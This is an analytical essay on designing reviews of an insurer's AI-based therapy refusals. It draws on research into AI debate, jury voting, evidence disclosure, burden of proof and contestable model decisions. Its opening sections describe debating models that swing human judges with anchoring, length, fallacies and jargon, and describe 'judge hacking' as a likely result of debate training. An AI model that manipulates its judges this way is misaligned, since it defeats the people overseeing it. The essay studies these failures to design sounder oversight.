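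An outside reviewer is therefore not automatically impartial. If the reviewer sees the refusal first, the patient has to overcome both the evidence against them and the model's reputation. The insurer could reduce the problem by having the reviewer record a provisional view before seeing the model's recommendation. If only refusals reached the reviewer, they would already know what the model recommended, so the insurer would need to mix in some approvals.

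### Verdicts that follow the style of argument

Judge hacking can happen even when the judge doesn't already lean to one side. Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known culprits and had models write a plain debate about each, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's main argument and rebuttal using one of four devices: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, extra length, fallacies or jargon. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

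The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if at least one of six model judges moved toward the altered side and none moved away from it. The result therefore applies to manipulation that had already worked on a model judge, and a random sample of bad arguments would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for arguments that win, and Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the debaters.

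The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the tricks may explain this difference, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some of these judges may have rejected a side first and found fault with its style afterwards. Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But each story had a fixed speaking order, with only two stories for each order, so this difference could come from the stories themselves.

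None of the devices depended on who the judge was. If the patient were the judge, a debater would know what the patient hoped to hear and could present a weak medical argument as the one that leads to treatment. A model acting as judge would have no such hope, but it could still be persuaded. Legal Futures, a trade publication, reports that when 20 AI systems were tested as judges in legal cases, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average.

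### What wanting an answer does to judgement

The judges in these four experiments had no stake in which answer was true. To apply the results to an affected party, we need to know whether wanting a conclusion changes how people handle evidence, an effect psychologists call motivated reasoning. In her review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argues that people look for reasons that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that might persuade a neutral observer.

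On that account, debate could have two opposite effects on a judge with a stake in the outcome. It would make some conclusions harder to defend. A patient who sees video of themselves climbing stairs cannot easily keep believing that they are unable to walk. But in each debate, one side also gives the judge a polished case for the answer they want, which a patient judging alone might fail to construct. In a close dispute, a debate might therefore make it easier to reach the preferred verdict in good conscience.

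Wanting a particular answer also affects how long people keep looking for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave students a strip of ordinary paper and said it was a saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it meant they were healthy. In the New York University experiment, the judge decided after each round whether to hear more. A judge with a stake in the outcome could, without intending to cheat, stop while the preferred side was ahead and continue while it was behind. Fixing the number of rounds in advance, as Rahman and colleagues did, removes this opportunity.

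In the most relevant experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had participants act as the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case file and guessed what a real judge had awarded. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, even though close guesses earned a cash bonus. The gap was smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that much of the bias arose during the reading.

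This makes it harder to separate a judge's beliefs from their stake, because a stake can create a belief. A patient who overturns a correct refusal may sincerely think it was wrong. It also casts doubt on paying judges for accuracy, as both Liu and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues did. Patients know which side they are on before they open the file, unlike the participants who learned their side late.

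Judges with a large stake would therefore probably gain less from debate than the 24 points seen among mistaken judges. Debate might correct errors that come from missing information, but it would do less about selective reading and would not change which outcome the judges prefer. This is an inference, however. Judges in the laboratory knew almost nothing about their questions, whereas a patient knows some of the facts better than either debater and could catch a false claim about them.

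A designer should also check whether the person really prefers one verdict. A patient deciding whether a model was right to recommend risky surgery has good reason to want the correct answer, since unnecessary surgery may injure them and a missed operation may kill them. They may still read the evidence with hope or fear, as the students with the paper strips did, but their situation resembles that of the judges in the debate experiments much more than a request for free therapy does.

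### Hearing both sides

Long before AI debate, lawyers claimed that opposing advocates protect against a judge who decides too soon. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). Participants decided an assault case, and some first saw other cases that led them to expect a finding against the defendant. Everyone then heard the same facts about the assault, either from one presenter or from two who each took a side. The expectation influenced the verdict less when there were two presenters.

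The experiment supports using debate rather than consultancy when the judge is someone like the doctor who has seen many patients recover. But the bias was an expectation that the experimenters had created shortly before, and the participants had no reason to want the defendant to lose. A belief built up over twenty years may be harder to shift, and a judge with a stake in the outcome poses a different problem.

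Recchia and colleagues obtained a similar but more limited result. In their first study, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis these participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. For the insurer, those questions correspond to the 200 mistaken refusals, so a procedure could be worthwhile even if it barely changed its reviewers' overall accuracy. The insurer would see this benefit only if it reported results for mistaken and correct refusals separately.

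Hearing both sides also means deciding who goes first. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time, then produced two versions of every debate, one in each order. A reviewer's office could do the same by showing half its reviewers the insurer's case first. If the verdicts differed between the halves, the office would know that order was affecting them. This would add almost no work, although with 20 reviewers the office could detect only a very large effect.

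### Panels and weighted votes

Several judges may do better than one who cannot be trusted. Adding judges makes a group more accurate when they make their errors independently and each is right more often than not. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei state in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*. Three such judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

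Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this idea to judge hacking in a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues discuss. To win a jury's majority vote, a dishonest debater needs a claim that most jurors get wrong, so enlarging the jury does not help if jurors share the same blind spots.

Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by the judges' reported confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. The two methods differ by only two groups out of 72 after the debate, so there is little evidence that weighting is better than a simple majority.

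Who sat on the panel mattered far more. With weighted votes, groups in which most members had a correct general belief were right 86.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most members had a mistaken one. Panels of models are also limited by who is on them. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time. That was only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

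Discussion did not help either. In a separate condition, Carro and colleagues let people talk in small groups after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Requiring these panels to agree made them less accurate. On this evidence, judges should vote separately. But the researchers assigned the statements that debaters in the study argued for, so the results cannot show how accurate a jury would be if a debater searched for its weakest point.

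A jury of refused patients would have the defect the theory warns about, because all its members would want refusals overturned. Weighting by confidence could make this worse, since a member who wants a particular verdict can claim to be certain. People in the experiment had no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

Giving the challenger one seat among neutral judges can make a panel less accurate overall. Suppose that two neutral judges are each right 70% of the time, independently, and that the challenger always votes to overturn. If the refusal was wrong, the panel overturns it unless both neutral judges make a mistake, so it is right 91% of the time. If the refusal was correct, the panel upholds it only when both neutral judges are right, which happens 49% of the time. If all 1,000 patients brought a challenge, the panel would decide 574 cases correctly, compared with 784 for three neutral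 judges of the same quality. The challenger's seat helps the 200 patients with good cases, but it also leads the panel to overturn many correct refusals.

The damage can be greater when the panel sets an amount. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky analyse panels of models that score outputs, and show that with standard polling a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. Suppose two doctors would award four and six weeks of therapy, and the patient, who also votes, asks for 52. The average is almost 21 weeks, while the median, or middle figure, is six. The median limits how much the patient can gain by asking for more, although the patient's vote still raises the award from five weeks, the doctors' average, to six.

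A better way to bring patients' experience onto a panel may be to choose people who no longer need anything from the insurer. Someone who finished stroke therapy two years ago and now has a different insurer knows what climbing stairs with a weak leg is like, and would gain nothing from the verdict. They might sympathise with the patient or overestimate what therapy can do because it worked for them. But those are beliefs, which the other judges and the evidence have some chance of correcting.

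## Choosing a procedure: who brings the evidence and who must prove what

Even an impartial panel can decide only on the evidence it receives, so a designer has to choose who gathers it. An adversarial procedure leaves this to the parties, while in a judge-led one the judge might order a medical examination or ask the insurer for a document. The designer must also set the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The patient and the insurer each know things the other does not, so one procedure and one burden may not suit every question in their dispute.

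AI debate is an unusually pure adversarial procedure, whereas real courts mix adversarial and judge-led methods. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, note that in civil cases the parties present most of the evidence even in countries with judge-led systems, where the judge mainly asks more questions and requests more material. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) also think the usual contrast is overdrawn. They trace the real differences between European and American courts to the parties' roles before trial, the methods of discovery, the judge's involvement and the techniques for questioning witnesses. Parisi, in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, represents the choice as a variable that runs from one system to the other. A review scheme could therefore let the parties argue about one question and have the judge investigate another.

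### Reading silence as bad news

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when conventional wisdom is right that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They assume that evidence is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. The New York University debates came close to meeting this assumption because debaters could reveal verbatim quotations from the story, but nothing guarantees that a model's own arguments are accurate.

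Suppose the insurer has tested its model on past stroke cases and has a report grading its reliability from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with each grade equally likely. It can show the judge the report or hide it, and the judge trusts the refusal more if the grade is high. If the judge assumed that a hidden report had the average grade of 3, an insurer with a 4 or 5 would show its report. Hidden reports would then have grades of 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so an insurer with a 3 would also show its report. That leaves grades 1 and 2, averaging 1.5, so an insurer with a 2 would show its report too. A sceptical judge can therefore treat a hidden report as a 1, and so learns the model's grade without an opponent's help.

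The judge must know that the report exists, what grades are possible and which way the insurer wants the verdict to go. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between the parties may be unnecessary when the judge is this well informed and strategically sophisticated. Competition is not generally enough to make up for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although the judge needs to know less if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

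If both sides had the report, even a naive judge who always took silence to mean a grade of 3 would reach the right answer. The patient would reveal a 1 or 2, the insurer would reveal a 4 or 5, and if neither spoke the grade would be 3. But the patient does not have the report, so an insurer whose model got a 2 can stay silent, and the judge will take the grade to be 3.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can reduce disclosure when each side can reveal only its own facts. In their example, two drug companies choose whether to disclose how well their drugs work. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, so a company that discloses alone loses sales to its rival. Both stay silent and each sells to 25% of customers, although each would sell to 34% if both disclosed. If each company could also reveal the facts about its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.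 Unlike a patient and an insurer, two copies of one model debating the same file can each reveal whatever the other hides.

People also tend to be less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 422 people played a game much like the example with the report. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and another player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, only players with a 1 should stay silent, but those with a 2 revealed it only 43% of the time. When players got no feedback, their guesses after a silence averaged 2.16, which was 27.8% too high. Players switched roles at random, and many who weren't sceptical enough of silence when guessing had used it to their advantage when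 they held the number.

When the experimenters disclosed the hidden number after every round, the overestimate fell to 13.1%, and by the last five rounds guesses were close to the truth. Giving players overall figures on how often people had revealed each number did not have this effect. A reviewer of insurance refusals normally gets no feedback, because nobody produces the missing report after the verdict. A review office could open the complete file after a sample of verdicts and show its judges what the insurer had withheld. On this evidence, that would work better than a general warning that insurers hide bad results.

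Silence is harder to interpret when a party may have no evidence to reveal. Suppose a walking test grades a patient's need for therapy from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, but half of the patients who challenge a refusal have never taken the test. Those with a 3, 4 or 5 will show the result. Those with a 1 or 2 will stay silent, because the judge cannot tell them from the untested. The average need among silent patients is about 2.6. Even a judge who reasons perfectly will therefore overrate patients hiding a low grade and underrate the untested ones, whose average is 3.

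The insurer could solve this problem by paying for a test in every challenge. A similar remedy is needed when the insurer itself offers no evidence, because an insurer that never tests its model has no bad report to hide. Jin and colleagues cite a theory that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. If the insurer had a duty to test its model and keep the results, it could not excuse its silence by saying it has no data.

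### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

In some cases, the judge will still get no decisive evidence from either side. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the burden of proof can make this lack of evidence informative. He compares a judge who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the investigating judge is on average as well informed as the parties, because a judge who hears both parties can assign the burden to learn the most from what they do and do not disclose. The comparison gives the adversarial procedure some advantage from the start because, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, each of the two advocates in Shin's model gets an independent piece of information, while the investigator gets only one.

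A simplified example shows how much it matters who bears the burden of proof. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes over whether the model had the patient's latest physiotherapy report when it refused care, and the report was missing in half of them. The insurer keeps the logs, so when the model had the report, the insurer can prove it 90% of the time. When the report was missing, the patient can prove it only 20% of the time. Neither side discloses evidence that would hurt its case.

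If the patient has the burden of proof, the judge gets 400 cases wrong, because 80% of the 500 patients with a good complaint cannot prove it. If the insurer has the burden, the judge gets 50 wrong, where the model had the report but the insurer cannot prove it. An investigator who discovers the truth in 55% of disputes, the average of the parties' two rates, would guess in the other 450 and get half of them, 225, wrong. The adversarial procedure is therefore either much better or much worse than the investigator, depending on who has the burden. If both parties could prove a true claim 55% of the time, the adversarial procedure would also produce 225 errors, so its advantage in this example comes entirely from the difference between the parties' rates.

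Let *a* be the chance that the patient can prove their claim when it is true, and *b* the chance that the insurer can prove its claim when that is true. If neither side proves anything, the odds that the patient is right become

prior odds × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

In the dispute about the missing report, the prior odds are even, *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9, so silence makes the odds 8 to 1 in the patient's favour.

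The prior odds can outweigh a gap in information. Only one refusal in five is wrong, so the prior odds that the patient is right are 1 to 4. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the insurer should lose after silence only if (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) is greater than 4. With *a* at 0.2, that means *b* must be above 0.8. But if wrongly withholding therapy does four times as much harm as wrongly paying for it, the judge's threshold for overturning falls to odds of 1 to 4, as in the earlier example. That threshold equals the prior odds, so the burden should fall on whichever side could more often prove its case if it were right.

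Human judges may not reason this way unprompted. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested Shin's account in disputes where the decisive facts never came out. The decision makers did not draw the inferences he had proposed, and those in the adversarial procedure were more likely than those in the judge-led one to split the disputed amount equally. In a dispute over stroke therapy, an equal split would mean half a course of treatment, which might be wrong whichever side was right. Writing the burden of proof into the rules for each question would be safer than expecting judges to work it out from the parties' silence.

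### When evidence is costly or exaggerated

In the examples so far, presenting evidence took no time or money. In an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, people disclosed almost everything when disclosure cost little and they decided one after another, but less when either condition was missing. A patient recovering from a stroke may need weeks to obtain a hospital record, while the insurer can retrieve a log in seconds, so the patient's silence is weaker evidence than the insurer's.

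Emons and Fluet analyse a dispute over an amount that both parties know and the judge does not. Suppose patients like this one need six weeks of therapy on average, and presenting proof costs either side as much as one week of therapy. In the adversarial procedure, the patient testifies if the need is at least seven weeks, and the insurer testifies if it is at most five. If the need is between five and seven weeks, neither testifies and the judge awards six, which is off by less than a week. The two sides never both testify, because one side's proof already reveals the true figure.

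A judge who controls the procedure has to decide whether to hear evidence before knowing whether the case is unusual. A judge-controlled procedure works well if accuracy matters very little, since the judge can avoid the cost of proof by hearing nobody, or if it matters a great deal, since the judge can always require proof. The adversarial procedure does better between those extremes. If patients' needs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two weeks, this middle range is wide, covering any harm from a one-week error between about 0.16 and 3.1 times the cost of presenting proof.

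Emons and Fluet then let the parties pay to exaggerate, for instance by hiring experts who charge more the further they depart from the truth. Whoever testifies exaggerates, and a judge who understands the incentives corrects for it. When the case is far enough from the average, the verdict is still right, but the party has wasted money on exaggerating. If the judge requires both sides to testify, each has less influence on the verdict and so exaggerates less. When exaggerating is expensive and a basic submission is cheap, the judge-led procedure is better regardless of how much accuracy matters.

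That correction depends on large exaggerations being harder to make than small ones. A language model can write an extreme claim as easily as a modest one, so a judge could learn little from how extreme the claim is. This is a reason to give most weight to evidence that someone can check, such as logs and test results, and less to either side's interpretation of it.

Adding another informed party may not help the judge. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing verifiable facts takes money or effort, parties may disclose less if they expect others to disclose more, and the judge can end up worse off. For example, a patient who expects a stroke charity to obtain the hospital records might not request them.

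A judge might also let each side question the other's witnesses to try to expose hidden evidence. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model parties who can conceal evidence but cannot lie. The questioner chooses questions that will sometimes make an honest witness look dishonest, and avoids the one that would let the witness explain. If the patient bears the burden of proof and has presented enough evidence to win, cross-examination doesn't change the overall chance of a wrong verdict, but fewer of the errors favour the patient and more favour the insurer. Patients who expect cross-examination are less likely to win, so they put less effort into gathering evidence, which makes verdicts less accurate.

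Fluet and Lanzi find that follow-up questions from the witness's own side correct much of this. For any given body of evidence, verdicts are then more accurate than with no cross-examination, although the discouraging effect on patients remains. The judge can ask these questions instead. If a scheme lets the insurer's model question a patient, the patient's representative or the judge should question the patient last.

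### How hard each side searches

Lawyers often defend the adversarial procedure by arguing that partisans search harder. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students acting as attorneys in a stabbing case that turned on self-defence. The students bought facts with points they believed would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. Half represented a client and stood to earn more if the client won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

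Partisans bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when the evidence was going against them. When 25% of the facts were in their favour, they bought an average of 26, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. The judge received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement, but the balance of those facts varied.

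| Share of discovered facts favouring one party | Share presented by two neutral attorneys | Share presented by two partisans | Share presented by that party's partisan and a neutral attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | About 50% | About 50% | 60% |
| 75% | About 75% | 64% | 88% |

Two partisans made the weaker side's case look stronger than the evidence they had found supported. Lind and colleagues think this protects against an unrepresentative first batch of evidence. But if the first batch was representative, using two partisans understates the stronger side's case. The extra searching might help some of the insurer's 200 patients whose files wrongly count against them, but it could also make many of the 800 correct refusals look doubtful.

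When a partisan attorney faced a neutral one in the experiment, the evidence presented was tilted towards the partisan's side, whatever the underlying evidence was. An insurer could easily create this arrangement by having its model defend the refusal while a neutral reviewer collected the patient's evidence. If the result carried over, evenly balanced evidence would reach the judge split 60% to 40% in the insurer's favour. A neutral helper is therefore a poor substitute for an advocate when the other side has an advocate.

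In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book on these experiments, Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had only one case. A busy lawyer might settle a weak case and spend the time on a better one. The objection applies to an insurer handling 1,000 refusals or a charity with many clients, but much less to a patient with only one case. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that college students could represent the wider public.

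Their main criticism was that the experimenters had compared caricatures of the two procedures. European trials also have opposing lawyers, who mostly suggest which evidence to hear. The judge asks most of the questions, and the lawyers can then add their own. In some of the experiments, the judge learned facts only by questioning the parties, which the critics considered a parody of the real procedure. They suggested that the best arrangement might lie between the two extremes. The 1973 experiment also measured only which evidence would reach a judge, not whether the judge would decide correctly after hearing it.

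Later theory gives some support to the finding that partisanship helps the weaker side. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, analyse parties who each offer the court an interpretation of the same evidence. Verdicts lean towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, but this bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at telling which interpretation is more likely.

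*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that an adversarial court relies on each side's most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator averages all the evidence. If five doctors recommend 4, 4, 5, 5 and 12 weeks of therapy, the average is six weeks, but the midpoint between the two sides' best evidence is eight. But the parties know more than the investigator, and Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither procedure is always better.

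Money can affect how much evidence a party brings as much as motivation does. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure costs society less for any given level of justice, but that private wealth limits how much each side can investigate. A patient may be more motivated than the insurer to find evidence but unable to pay for an expert. In an experiment by Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), the judge-led procedure reduced spending on litigation but also resulted in fewer settlements. If the judge ordered and paid for one examination, the patient's savings would not determine how much evidence there is.

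### Matching the procedure to the question

The right procedure for a question probably depends on who knows the decisive facts. If both sides know something about them, a party with a partial clue knows what to ask about and has more reason than the judge to ask. If only one side knows them, the other cannot tell what to ask for, and a judge who can order documents and tests may uncover more.

This is a conjecture, not an experimental finding. In standard debate, the debaters mostly share their knowledge, since two copies of a model usually know the same things. A dispute between a patient and an insurer contains both kinds of question, which the insurer could sort as follows.

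| Question | Who knows most | Who should lead the search | Who should lose if the evidence does not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use the right records, and is it reliable for such patients? | Insurer | Judge | Insurer |
| What can the patient do at home? | Patient | Judge, with help from a therapist | Patient, after a free examination |
| Do the medical records show a need for therapy? | Both, in part | The parties | Whichever side could more often prove its case, if wrongly withholding care is four times as harmful |
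| Does the policy cover the therapy? | Both have the wording, but the insurer knows how it has applied it | The parties | Insurer |

The case for a judge-led search is clearest when the questions are about the model. A patient cannot argue effectively about software they have never seen, and even with a right to see the reasons for the refusal, they might not know which log to request. The judge could ask the insurer for the file the model used, the model's test results on similar patients, and a second run with the disputed fact corrected. Few human decision makers could repeat a decision so easily with one fact changed. If the patient says they can walk 20 metres and the file records 200, a second run would show whether the error affected the recommendation.

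To prevent speculative challenges, the judge could first require the patient to identify a specific error, such as the wrong walking distance. The patient would not have to show that the error mattered, because only the insurer can test whether it did.

If the insurer cannot show that the model used the right records, the judge should ignore the model's recommendation and decide afresh whether the patient needs the therapy. The judge should not award the therapy automatically, because a defect in the model's file does not prove that the patient needs care. Automatic awards would also encourage patients with weak medical cases to focus on finding faults in the software.

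The patient knows the most about their life at home, which would normally be a reason to give them the burden of proof. But a patient who has never had a walking test cannot produce a result, and one who struggles to speak may describe real difficulties poorly. The judge should therefore ask the questions, and the insurer should pay for an examination before anyone draws a conclusion from missing evidence. If the patient can attend and refuses without a good reason, the judge has some basis for inferring that the results would have hurt the patient's case. Pain remains difficult because the sceptical judge's reasoning does not apply to something no examination can verify directly.

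Argument between the parties is a good way to decide whether the medical records show a need for therapy, provided that both have the records. Each can then point out what the other omits, although the patient may need help to recognise which entries matter. The same is true of the policy's wording. The insurer should bear the burden of proof on coverage because it knows how it has treated similar claims and can produce those decisions if they support its reading.

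Dividing a dispute this way puts the patient at a disadvantage if they bear the burden of proof on every question, because they must establish both that they need the therapy and that the policy covers it. Suppose that each of the 200 wrongly refused patients has an 80% chance of proving each point, independently. Only 64% would prove both, so the judge would overturn 128 of the wrong refusals. If the insurer had to disprove coverage instead, and could not do so when the policy covered the care, the judge would overturn 160.

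## Deciding what the challenger is shown

Requiring patients to name a specific error before anyone investigates is fair only if they can learn enough to name one. Suppose a policy pays for therapy unless the patient can walk 100 metres unaided, and a stroke patient can walk 20 metres unaided or 150 metres with a frame. The insurer's model could wrongly refuse this patient in at least three ways. The input could be wrong, if the file gives the unaided distance as 200 metres. The rule could be wrong, if the insurer told the model to refuse anyone who can walk 10 metres. Or the model could misapply the correct rule to a correct file by counting the 150 metres with a frame.

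The refusal letter could look the same in all three cases. A designer can choose among five things to show the patient, and each helps with a different error.

| What the patient sees | Error it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model was used | None by itself | Everything except the need to ask |
| The inputs about them | Wrong input | Whether the mistake changed the result |
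| The rule | Wrong rule | Whether the model followed it |
| The reasons | Sound rule misapplied | Anything the reasons omit |
| The model's error record | A weakness with one kind of patient | Whether this refusal is one of the errors |

### From notice to the error record

People cannot challenge a model if they do not know anyone used one. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defenders' offices, which represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked about software that police and laboratories use to recognise faces, locate gunshots and interpret DNA. Several defenders believed that police had hidden their use of facial recognition and disclosed only that a witness had picked the client out of a set of photographs. Others had not realised that DNA reports they received came from software, because the reports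 did not indicate this in words they knew.

Even defence lawyers who knew about a face match often could not challenge it. Prosecutors called the match an investigative lead and did not introduce it as evidence, so the defence had no right to a hearing on its reliability. An insurer could similarly describe its model as a guide for the doctor who signs the refusal. Notice should therefore cover any output that a person read before deciding, not only fully automated decisions.

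Showing patients the data the system used about them takes little effort and probably exposes more errors than anything else on the list. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a bank that refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. An explanation of the refusal might reveal the mistake, but asking her to check the record would be simpler. Huang and Grote think this would guarantee that any error in the data was found. That seems too optimistic for a hospital file, since a patient can check a recorded walking distance but not most of the test results.

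To find a wrong rule, the patient has to compare what the model does with what the policy covers. If the insurer gave a language model written instructions, it can disclose them. A model that learned from past cases may have no written rule, but the insurer can still disclose what the model predicts. If the model predicts how long similar patients stayed in rehabilitation, while the policy pays for care as long as it is medically necessary, the patient can see the mismatch without seeing any code.

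Reasons show how the model applied the rule to the facts. If this patient received a letter with the reason "you can walk 150 metres, which is above the limit", they would immediately see that the model had not taken the walking frame into account.

The error record shows how likely a decision is to be wrong, but it doesn't identify a specific mistake. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 1,000 refused patients live alone, and that 60 of those 100 refusals were wrong. A judge who knew only that a patient lived alone would start from a 60% chance that the refusal was wrong, instead of 20%, and a neutral judge with no other evidence would overturn it. But the record has to cover cases like the one in dispute. One defender told Jin and Salehi that they had seen no test of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might confuse it. Another asked a company for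 its bug reports and learned that there were none.

### Explanations that help only next time

Much of the research on explaining models to the people they affect concerns recourse, which means helping someone get a different result in future. A common tool is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This is useful to someone who accepts the refusal and can earn more, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. A bank could give the same kind of explanation for every loan it correctly refuses.

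*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes the difference precise. In the insurance case, let y be 1 if the patient needs the therapy and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the probability of need given the true facts x, and let τ be the probability above which the insurer has decided to pay. The insurer doesn't know p and may not know x, so it uses the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded facts x̃, and pays if p̂(x̃) > τ. A refusal is *normatively contestable* if the patient did need the therapy (y = 1). It is *epistemically contestable* if a correct reading of the true facts would have led the insurer to pay (p(x) > τ).

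Counterfactual explanations establish a weaker claim, that the model gets some similar case wrong, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *somewhere contestability*. One of their counterexamples can be adapted to therapy. Suppose the threshold τ is 50% and the model doubles the true probability for patients with little need. A patient whose true probability is 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while a slightly sicker patient at 26% gets 52% and is approved. If the first patient learns how small a change would have reversed the result, the model will look arbitrary. The model is faulty, but its mistake was approving the second patient, and it was right to refuse the first.

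They found a similar oddity in a model trained on German credit data, which rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. A larger loan should not be easier to get, so the model must be wrong about some similar application, though this applicant may still have been a bad risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that two other popular methods have similar limits: LIME, which estimates the direction in which each fact pushed the result, and Anchors, which finds a set of facts that is nearly always enough to produce it.

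They propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is an incorrect input whose correction reverses the output. A challenger who uses this evidence assumes that the model is otherwise right. The insurer already relies on the model, so it can hardly reject the model's answer once the distance is corrected. An independent judge is not committed to the model and would still have to ask whether the patient needs the therapy.

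A challenge may also rest on evidence the model never considered, such as a student's early drafts when software has accused the student of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker interprets all of it perfectly. A judge who hears only what a patient chose to submit is in a weaker position. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the two sides' goals are aligned, and leave open who should supply the evidence when they are not.

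The last is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose the insurer trains 100 such models and 30 would approve the patient. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on whether refusal or approval is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this patient. This disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at the case, but weak evidence for overturning the refusal, because most of the models agree with it.

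Huang and Grote set a lower standard for the evidence. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They distinguish a triggering standard for starting a review from an overturn standard for reversing the result, and adopt the triggering standard. A scheme needs both standards. Many of the 200 wrongly refused patients would never get a review if they had to meet the overturn standard first. But if meeting the triggering standard were enough to reverse a refusal, patients could get a course of therapy by pointing to any oddity in the model.

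Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave aside. If a model would have offered an applicant an interview had they been white, with everything else unchanged, the dependence on race is itself the error. But the applicant needs to see that counterfactual, and a company could choose to reveal a harmless one, such as the effect of another year's experience. Combinations of characteristics matter too, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. The number of combinations to change grows quickly, from seven with three yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 with ten.

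Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker's help. The stroke patient could ask for a second run of the model at 20 metres, but the insurer should not be the only one able to run it. When defence lawyers asked a laboratory to rerun its DNA software, the laboratory sometimes told the prosecutors about the request, which gave away the defence's strategy. A review office with its own access to the model could run a patient's questions without alerting the insurer.

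### Whether written reasoning shows what the model did

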